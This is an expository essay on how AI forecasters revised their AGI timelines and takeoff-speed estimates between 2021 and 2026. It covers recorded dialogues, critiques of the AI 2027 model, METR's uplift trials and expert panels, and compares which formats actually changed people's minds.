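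Erdil's jump to 95% at stage 5 surprised Cotra, who said that an AI able to do machine learning research might not be able to do everything else. Erdil had imagined an AI running the entire laboratory. If it did only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. So the two disagreed about the step that matters most for takeoff, from AI that automates AI research to AI that can do anything, and they discovered this only because he had written down a number.

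All three approved Habryka's closing summary, which had not happened in 2021. Kokotajlo later said that he and others had repeated the exercise several times. Participants found writing out their own median scenario more useful than discussing it.

### How the three changed their minds

The participants returned to the discussion around the start of 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. Cotra's timelines were "substantially shorter", and she placed them close to those of a reviewer who had put himself about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, at about 7 years (the geometric mean of 13 and 4). Erdil's median had dropped from 40 years away to 30. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians had narrowed from about 36 years to about 28.

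Their views converged, but none of them attributed this to the conversation. Cotra cited AI's performance on programming tasks that take people a few hours, which had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. Erdil mainly cited revenue. In 2023 he had said that in his median world, an AI might win gold at the mathematical olympiad in five years and single laboratories might earn around $30 billion a year in ten years. The reviewer pointed out that OpenAI was on trend to reach that revenue in 2026. The dialogue did help here, because Erdil had made forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

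Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much the lack of useful AI assistants mattered. Cotra had expected AI to book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it before it could do hour-long programming tasks. That had not happened, which she took as a reason for longer timelines. Kokotajlo gave it little weight because he had expected useful assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence. Cotra said that if useful assistants had arrived along with the programming ability, her timelines would have matched his.

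Kokotajlo commented a few years after the dialogue that the world was "roughly at stage 4 now", a few months behind his scenario. His 2023 answers implied that at that stage he would give AGI by 2027 a 90% chance. In November 2025, however, his median for a demanding kind of AGI was 2030, which implies less than an even chance by 2027. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and the scenario ran late, but he seems to have misjudged how he would respond to events he had described.

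The best test in the exchange came from a dinner conversation. Kokotajlo has many ideas for AI experiments but doesn't write code. He expected that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he would need for most of them. By his account, Erdil thought this would probably not happen within fifteen years. If it happened within four, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. This is a better test than the transfer crux, which would bring their views together only if it came out one way.

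### Cotra and Narayanan on a speed limit

Erdil suspected that the models based on computing power were missing something, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought he knew what it was. In April 2025 the magazine Asterisk published a conversation in which Narayanan and Cotra questioned each other without a moderator. Neither gave a median or a probability.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had just published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations have to change how they work before a new tool is much use to them, and they adopt it slowly where mistakes are costly. In the long run, they think machines may do most mental work, as they already do most physical work, and people will control the machines and decide what to use them for.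 In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces the emphasis on diffusion to a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue between Cotra and Narayanan, describes a speed limit that comes from the need to learn on the job. An AI that books travel or drives a car has to learn from real failures, which take time to collect, and people don't like being test subjects. Cotra asked what would happen if AI could learn mostly from games, code and simulations and transfer those skills to the real world. Narayanan agreed that this would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". Transfer had also been the crux in 2023, with a different sceptic.

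Narayanan was unusually willing to name evidence that would move him:

- a small team builds an agent that shops or plans weddings reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell
- a developer produces a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the laboratory
- a general-purpose assistant that he would want to use arrives in 2025 or 2026
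- records from inside AI companies show staff deferring to AI across broad areas, including team leadership and large purchases

Cotra proposed most of these tests herself but didn't say which result would persuade her of Narayanan's view. She named transfer as something that would distinguish their positions, so continued failure to transfer should count against hers. The assistant is a poor crux for this pair because, according to Cotra's comment on the 2023 dialogue, a good assistant would have shortened her timelines as well as Narayanan's.

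Cotra and Narayanan found their main disagreement when Cotra described the future that worried her most. In it, companies use AI almost entirely to speed up research towards superintelligence, and put off building a good personal assistant because it will be easy to build afterwards. The rest of the world would then see most of the effects late and all at once. Narayanan called this "a key point of disagreement" and said that slow takeoff was core to his thinking. He expected the effects outside the companies to be gradual, whatever happened inside them. Cotra suggested that he was asking when AI would have replaced every last job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, while she was asking where the first explosive consequence would appear.

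Cotra's worry is closer to Yudkowsky's 2021 view than to Christiano's. Narayanan's slow takeoff also differs from Christiano's, since Narayanan expected change over decades rather than years.

Asked why there would be plenty of warning, Narayanan gave three reasons. Progress is continuous by default, research can be organised to keep it continuous, and policy is in a very bad place without continuity, because one could then justify almost any precaution, the way one might prepare for aliens who could land tomorrow. Only the first is evidence about how AI will develop. Researchers and companies could choose to keep progress continuous, as the second suggests, but Cotra feared that companies would not. The third is a reason to want continuity.

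Cotra made the most progress by asking about hypothetical cases. In one, a 2025 trial had shown that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would rather screen the materials and check buyers' identities than pause AI development. When she pressed him, he accepted that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and freely available models were well behind the best ones. They still disagreed about restricting freely available models in advance. Narayanan thought governments would lose legitimacy if they limited people's freedom over speculative risks.

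Narayanan and Cotra agreed most fully on transparency. Narayanan strongly supported measures that would show outsiders how companies use AI internally, and called them a way to achieve continuity. Cotra wanted the same information because it would let her judge whether the scenario she feared was happening. This agreement matters for their dispute because the evidence that would do most to change Narayanan's mind is inside the companies, where he can't see it.

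Narayanan also questioned turning disagreements into narrow yes-or-no forecasts. He preferred to collect many indicators and judge which worldview fitted them better. His objection is reasonable, but his approach gives no number to compare before and after the conversation. A LessWrong reader who wrote *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* found the conversation surprisingly hard to compress. The reader was looking for statements that stand alone, and suspected that Narayanan's claims were hard to summarize because they depend on their context.

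### From rival scenarios to a joint statement

AI 2027, also published in April 2025, is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. They expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate sharply once AIs automate AI research, and they think superintelligence will more likely than not follow within a decade. They take seriously the prospect of technology familiar from science fiction after that, such as swarms of solar collectors around the sun. They think the pace of progress depends on the research loop inside a few companies, and that slow adoption elsewhere hardly affects it.

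The two camps first met in debates. In Bankless' *AI Debate*, a 70-minute podcast from 4 June 2025, Kokotajlo debated Narayanan. Lifland debated Kapoor, and dkalish reports that they agreed AGI wouldn't come overnight but disagreed about when it would come. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the existence of a strict speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, including a section that explains why it is hard to find a middle ground with AI 2027.

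In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington. The participants spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a statement of what they did agree on, and the two camps rewrote it until it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

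The text defines strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and cooperates at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply. It has eleven points of agreement, most of which come with a qualification from one side or both:

| Agreed | Where the two sides part |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | The AI 2027 team thinks this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
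| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it, because building it needs feedback from the real world |
| 3. Most current benchmarks will probably saturate within a few years | How far the scores reflect real usefulness |
| 4. AI may still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | The AI 2027 team agrees "only barely" about strong AGI |
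| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | The AI 2027 team expects something far bigger to follow quickly |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
| 7. Current AIs must not control critical systems | The AI 2027 team might allow it later, with rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Companies should accept transparency rules and outside audits | None stated |
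| 9. Governments need their own expertise | None stated |
| 10. Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether automated research could cause an explosion at all |

Points 1 and 2 are the kind of if-then statements that Sabien counted as a win for a double crux. But point 2 is nearly true by definition, because an AI that does everything better than people would disrupt almost any economy. The two sides agree only on what comes before and after the transition from ordinary AI to strong AGI. Their agreement doesn't cover the more interesting question of how long the transition lasts, which is the old question about takeoff. In a footnote, the AI 2027 team adds that AI might stop being normal sooner if the transition is long.

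Point 4 also changes how informative Narayanan's evidence would be. In April he said that a working general assistant by 2026 would greatly change his view. By November, neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Failure until then would therefore favor neither side, and only an early success would distinguish the two views.

In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probability of strong AGI by any date, although they expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. The statement doesn't cover whether to restrict freely available models or pause development, which Cotra and Narayanan had disputed. It also omits two of the AI 2027 team's six objections, about giving speculative risks a low priority and about preparing for distant ones. Neither side said what observation would change its mind, a question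 that a reader raised in the comments. The closest thing to an answer is a sentence that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted from an earlier post of theirs, which says they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Some credences did change over the same months. The AI 2027 team gave its medians for strong AGI at two dates:

| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
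| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three moved two to four years towards the slower view. They attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and didn't mention the discussions. Without numbers from Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody can say how much of the gap closed.

A shared text is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind, because the people writing it keep only what they can all already sign. They can list eleven agreements without anyone changing position. These five wrote that their predictions for the next few years already overlapped, so they had found an existing agreement. Yudkowsky and Christiano had found a similar overlap in 2021 but treated it as a failure to find a bet. Publishing the overlap, as the five did, was more useful, since a politician who hears two famous camps quarrelling would not guess that both want outside audits.

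### 2026

The public debate continued after the joint statement. In June 2026, the technology podcast Hard Fork (2026) released a conversation with Kapoor and Kokotajlo, recorded live in San Francisco. According to the programme's description, Kapoor argues that AI will spread through society like a normal technology, while Kokotajlo argues that an unprecedented acceleration is imminent. This is the same contrast as in 2025, but it is weak evidence about either man's credences because producers have reason to advertise a contrast.

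Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI 2027 team had also said that they were working on metrics to show, ahead of time, which future was arriving. Unlike the statement, such metrics could require both sides to commit to what a result meant before seeing it. In May 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) addressed part of the problem by proposing to test AI on real tasks outside the laboratory. In the first announced experiment, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which a person had to fix.

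A test that puts an agent's app in a real store is close to the kind of evidence Narayanan had asked for, since the app is subject to reviewers and rules that a benchmark leaves out. If the agent needs rescuing once but does nearly everything else unaided, the rescue fits his emphasis on reliability and the rest fits Kokotajlo's expectations. The paper's 18 authors include Narayanan and Kapoor but nobody from the AI 2027 team, so it isn't the promised joint measure, and its results don't commit that team to anything.

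## Formats that changed forecasts

Eight weeks of organised argument in FRI's 2023 project changed forecasts only a little. Other people have publicly changed their forecasts of AI progress by much more and written down their reasons. Most of these forecasts are about when AI will be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. These timelines bear on takeoff because the usual route to a fast takeoff begins with AI doing AI research.

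No study seems to have compared the formats directly on takeoff. The cases differ in who took part, what they forecast and what else happened at the time, so it is easier to show that a forecast changed than that the format caused the change.

### Criticism of a published model

The AI 2027 team published a timelines model with its scenario in April 2025 and offered to pay for useful criticism of it. The model forecast when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

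One version of the model extended a trend measured by METR, which had given the same tasks to AI systems and human programmers. An AI's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, doubling every four and a half months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

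The team gave 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out the equation for this curve, which the team had described only in words. titotal is a computational physicist who writes under that name. The time that n doublings take, in months, is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

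This never reaches 45, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. Rearranging gives the horizon H after t months:

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

| Months from start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
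| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

For 2030, the formula gives a complex number, which means nothing as a length of time.

The superexponential curve also makes the forecasters' disagreement nearly disappear. If a working year is 2,000 hours, Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. The model would reach Lifland's threshold about 28 months after Jurkovic's with steady doubling, but less than eight months after it on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user found something similar by starting the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median date for a superhuman coder only moved to 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026.

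titotal accepted that a strange curve can be a useful approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for this one and found very little. The team had fixed the 10% figure without explaining it or allowing for uncertainty about it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. One of the arguments for the curve, that companies now release models sooner after training them, pointed towards slower growth if it pointed anywhere. Lifland agreed to remove it.

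The team accepted several criticisms in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published late in 2025, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The most important correction concerned how much AI speeds up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. The model put this speed-up at 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87. titotal had noticed that something was wrong by running the model backwards, which implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years and so contradicted the team's own estimates.

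Fixing this mistake alone delayed the median by nine months. After the team made all the corrections the two critics prompted, and a few small ones of its own, Lifland's median in this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland's personal forecast had been 2030 from the start, because he allowed for mistakes he expected in the model. The corrections therefore brought the model close to his forecast. He still moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections.

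The two sides moved apart on the superexponential curve. After thinking about it more, the team said it should have given the curve more than 45%. It argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon can become infinite in finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. It also argued that the skills long tasks need, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge does, so later doublings should be easier. In response to the nanosecond experiment, the team said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a much weaker AI would be at an earlier point on the curve. That is a fair answer, but it makes the forecast depend on knowing where on the curve AI is now.

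While preparing the reply, the team noticed that some of the people who disagreed with it meant something different by "time horizon". The team measured a task by how long it takes a person, while the others meant its inherent difficulty, such as how many steps it has. An infinite horizon makes sense under the first definition, because the AI only has to do everything people can do, but it sounds absurd under the second. On the scale of four results, this counted as progress in mapping the dispute.

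Criticism can make a model's forecast earlier or later. According to the same reply, correcting some important inputs to an earlier takeoff model by researcher Tom Davidson moves its median forecast for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

### A changed forecast of takeoff speed

The team then rebuilt its model, and in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) it explained how the results differed. With Lifland's median settings, the old model had produced a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve. The new one produced it in December 2031, five years later. The team divided the delay roughly as follows:

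| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| The leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from METR's measurements, which had risen more slowly than the old settings predicted. Most of the rest came from thinking harder about the problem. One error was that the team had assumed, without realising it, that software never gets harder to improve.

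The new model also changed the numerical forecast of takeoff itself, which hardly any other exercise has done. The key quantity, b, is the time one doubling of AI's contribution to research takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, once AI does all the research. It was 0.5 in Yudkowsky's 2008 model of the chip industry and in the sequence Christiano offered him in 2021, and about 0.7 in the AI 2027 model. In the new model's median case it is 1.2, counting only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

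If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.7, infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years. If b is 1.2, ten doublings take about 26 years. The full model also includes growth in computing power and further automation of coding, so takeoff in the median case would be much faster than that. The team was very uncertain about b, which was below 1 in 38% of its simulations and no higher than in the old model in 17%.

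Most of the change in b came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed that speed in 2021 and ended with one bet on mathematics, while the AI 2027 team gathered data on several measures and used it to set the estimate.

The new model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automation of coding within one year and a 43% chance that it would within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment. He expected little evidence about takeoff speed to appear in the following year, and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the model's inputs.

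In August 2026 the team changed the model again. Its simulations now include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better method, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimates of how quickly research taste improves, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research.

### Two forecasters who kept a record

Kokotajlo and Lifland have recorded their median dates for AGI more regularly than most people who argue about AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland collected the dates and the reasons for most of the changes. The April 2026 figures in the table are derived from the team's statement that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

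| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | 4 |

The gap shrank from 31 years to 3 in less than four years. Lifland's 2021 figure is for transformative AI, a slightly different milestone, but that difference is much too small to explain the convergence.

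Nearly all the change was in Lifland's forecasts, and he gave several reasons for it. In 2022, he saw that he had badly underestimated how fast language models would improve on two standard tests. By January 2024, he had seen GPT-4 and perhaps absorbed Cotra's reasons for shortening her own timelines. He was less sure why he changed his forecast again in mid-2024, but thought it was partly because he spent a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Later that year, early versions of the AI 2027 model gave earlier dates than he had expected.

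Kokotajlo moved towards Lifland's view once, in February 2025, when he changed his median from 2027 to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had been developing. The argument combined estimates of when AI would master a set of research tasks and how long it would then take to close each remaining gap between that AI and a real engineer. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in gains from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions.

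These forecasts probably moved partly because the two men spent months on one project. Lifland had to put numbers into a model that Kokotajlo would also use, and each could see which inputs made their dates differ. But a group can also agree because its members want to get along or hear the same arguments from the same friends. Lifland had this concern in 2021, when he discounted short timelines because people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. His account can't show how much of his later change came from evidence rather than from the people around him.

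After April 2025 the two moved in parallel, first later and then earlier. The latest large change was in April 2026, and they explained it in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It concerned the "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave these reasons:

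- METR had published a new version of its time horizons, and newly tested models continued the faster trend it showed.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need a horizon of three years. After using Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him, he changed this to one year.
- Revenue from coding agents had grown very quickly, and several AI researchers whom the two respected still expected automated research sooner than they did.

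The two men's forecasts were a little over two years apart before the update and about two years apart after it. Both men had seen the same news and changed their forecasts by similar amounts.

At the end of December, Kokotajlo said he would expect automation sooner if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The growth continued, and he moved his forecast earlier, as he had said he would. He had also written that some private information made him expect his next update to be towards shorter timelines. By the rules of probability, someone who expects to update in a known direction should do so immediately, because a forecast is already an average over the evidence that might arrive.

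Small changes in these forecasts may not mean much. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely and found he was close to Lifland on both main milestones. He said his views were not very stable on reflection.

### Deferring to a colleague

The August 2026 update by AI Futures Project made the dates slightly earlier again and added two ways of calculating them. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals until it is large enough for an automated coder.

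Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings and roughly 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, after an adjustment for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months to allow for bias in the surveys and because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, whose own sense was that progress was slower. With 3.6 months, the same calculation gives an automated coder in November 2027, about six months earlier than with 5 months.

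Aumann's theorem implies that people should routinely update when someone else changes their mind, but participants in the takeoff debates rarely write down that they have done so. This case was also between colleagues, whereas most of the sceptics in FRI's project would have ignored a change of mind on the other side.

The team also compared actual events with the AI 2027 scenario, item by item. In April it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August about 70–90% as fast. Anyone can repeat this comparison with a scenario that makes enough specific predictions. It can't settle a dispute about takeoff until events reach the part of the scenario on which the two sides disagree, and in 2025 their predictions for the years before then already overlapped.

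The team's three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. The team found this somewhat encouraging but admitted that its existing views might have subconsciously biased its choice of inputs. It also announced that its future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Only some of the team had already been forecasting on that basis, so the earlier figures are harder to compare with the new ones.

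### An experiment with predictions recorded first

Uplift is an input to takeoff that people can measure now. METR measured it in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists predicted 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

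The tasks took 19% *longer* with AI, an uplift of about 0.84. All three groups had predicted the wrong direction. After the trial, the programmers still estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which was four points below their prediction, while the measured result was 43 points below it. People who had just done the work could not tell whether AI had helped, which is a reason to be careful with the staff surveys that forecasters use to estimate uplift.

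Lifland seems to have changed his forecast partly because of the trial. In July 2025, the month METR published the result, he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections to the model and "downlift". "Downlift" almost certainly refers to METR's finding, though he didn't say how much of the two-year change was due to it.

METR then ran a follow-up, which found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid it, and those who did join held back particular tasks. Many participants also now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR is redesigning the study as a result.

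The uplift method shows how much depends on the answer. The table uses Kokotajlo's doubling time and his threshold of 20, counts from August 2026, and changes only the present uplift:

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Upper figure in METR's follow-up | May 2029 |
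| 1.04 | Lower figure in METR's follow-up | April 2030 |

METR's figures are older than the others, and AI has improved since. Even so, estimates of a single number that could in principle be measured today differ enough to move the date by more than two and a half years. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound and relied more on the survey and on an estimate of Greenblatt's. That is reasonable given METR's own doubts about its sample. But the experiment, which began as the strongest evidence in the field, now influences his forecast less than people's opinions of their own productivity do.

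The trial's main advantage over an argument is that the predictions and the result were on the same scale, and forecasters could not reinterpret their predictions afterwards. Forecasters learned much less about takeoff, since someone can accept that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025 and still expect the uplift to double every few months.

### A panel that answers the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute began the three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025, partly because a single survey can't show whether people are changing their minds. The panel collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

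Panels like this can separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts. Suppose two experts expect AGI in 2035 and 2055, and each has a standard deviation of ten years around their own date. The variance within each forecast is 100, and the variance between their two dates is also 100, for a total of 200. If the experts talked until they agreed on 2045 without becoming any more certain, the total would fall only by half, to 100.

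Measuring change takes longer, and the panel didn't repeat an earlier question until its eighth wave, in spring 2026, when it asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040. The same wave asked about AGI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

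Lifland's median for an AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all mental tasks was about 17 years earlier than the panel's 2050, even though his milestone is at least as hard to reach as the panel's. He and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts by a year and a half in April, which looks small compared with that gap, and the team's repeated revisions have not brought its forecasts near the panel's.

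The Forecasting Research Institute designed the panel's fourth wave to find out whether panellists expected AI to speed up its own development, the mechanism behind fast takeoff. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert was probably substantially underestimating progress. This kind of feedback could move the panel towards the forecasters who expect faster progress, if the experts regard benchmarks as a good guide.

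Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the actual results and found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But a person can also have long timelines because they think high scores mean less. Epoch AI gave Lifland and Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded, as an example of this difference. A high score may not bring such a pair closer together, because both may have predicted it.

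Outside criticism has improved the panel too. Some questions asked panellists to predict what share of their fellow panellists would later choose a particular description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as though they were the experts' probabilities. But an expert who answers 23% may be certain that about 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, or may think there is a 23% chance that everyone will. After complaints, the institute reworded its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, and titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, published an explanation of the error. These corrections changed what readers could conclude from the forecasts, but the forecasts stayed the same.

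### A joint test in consciousness science

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on takeoff that the two sides designed together. The Cogitate Consortium published a large example from consciousness research in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of two rival theories designed the experiments with neutral researchers. Before anyone collected data, they registered their conflicting predictions and what each result would mean.

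Integrated information theory locates conscious experience mainly in the back of the brain. Its supporters predicted that areas there would stay active and synchronised for as long as a person looked at a picture. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity there when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The neutral researchers tested 256 people with three methods of recording brain activity.

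Both theories got some predictions right and failed on important ones. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchronisation that integrated information theory required. They found information about the picture in part of the frontal cortex, but generally not the second burst of activity that the other theory predicted when the picture disappeared. Neither side gave up its theory. In September 2023, a few months after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, which made the wider dispute more bitter.

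The supporters did not concede, even though they had agreed in advance which results would count against their theories. Hanson and Yudkowsky had made no such agreement before AlphaGo Zero. Each theory includes many claims, so its supporters could give up one prediction and keep the rest. Forecasters who have given a date or a probability have less room to do this. The consortium's work was more useful to scientists who had no theory to defend, because they could compare the registered predictions with the results and see which had failed.

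## Why the exchanges described the disagreement and did not close it

The table compares the main exchanges about takeoff and the dates relevant to it. The last column includes only written records of changed views, so "none recorded" can mean that nobody changed their mind or that nobody asked.

| Exchange | Time spent | Aim | Crux named | Movement recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog debate, 2008 | About two months | Never agreed | "Locality", for Hanson only | None recorded |
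| Their live debate, 2011 | One event | Win a vote on a motion | Locality | None by the speakers; a small swing to Hanson in the audience |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano's chat logs, 2021 | Ten weeks, on and off | Explain both views and find a bet | How an AI's time to foom shrinks; how crowded the key field will be | Side issues only |
| The olympiad bet, 2021–2025 | A few hours, then a wait of nearly four years | Score two forecasts | The olympiad itself, for Christiano only | Christiano accepted the result; nobody published a new takeoff estimate |
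| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Four months | Forecast and persuade | None | Very little in either group |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Eight weeks | Find the sources of disagreement | Dangerous autonomy found by METR | Medians from 0.10% to 0.12% and from 25% to 20% |
| Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023 | Three hours | Compare timelines | Transfer to new tasks | Gap in medians down from 36 to about 28 years, which they put down to events |
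| Cotra and Narayanan, 2025 | One conversation | Question each other | Transfer to the real world | One conditional concession on pausing |
| AI 2027 and "normal technology" camps, 2025 | Two-day workshop and several months of drafting | State common ground | None agreed | None attributed to the talks |
| Criticism of the AI 2027 model, 2025 | Several months | Find errors | Particular model inputs | Model's median about two years later |
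| Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts, 2021–2026 | Five years | Keep dated forecasts | Particular model inputs | Gap down from 31 to about 4 years |

Most of these exchanges identified a crux for at least one side, but only the last two rows show a large change that the participants credited even partly to each other's arguments.

### Many reasons, and no single one that decides

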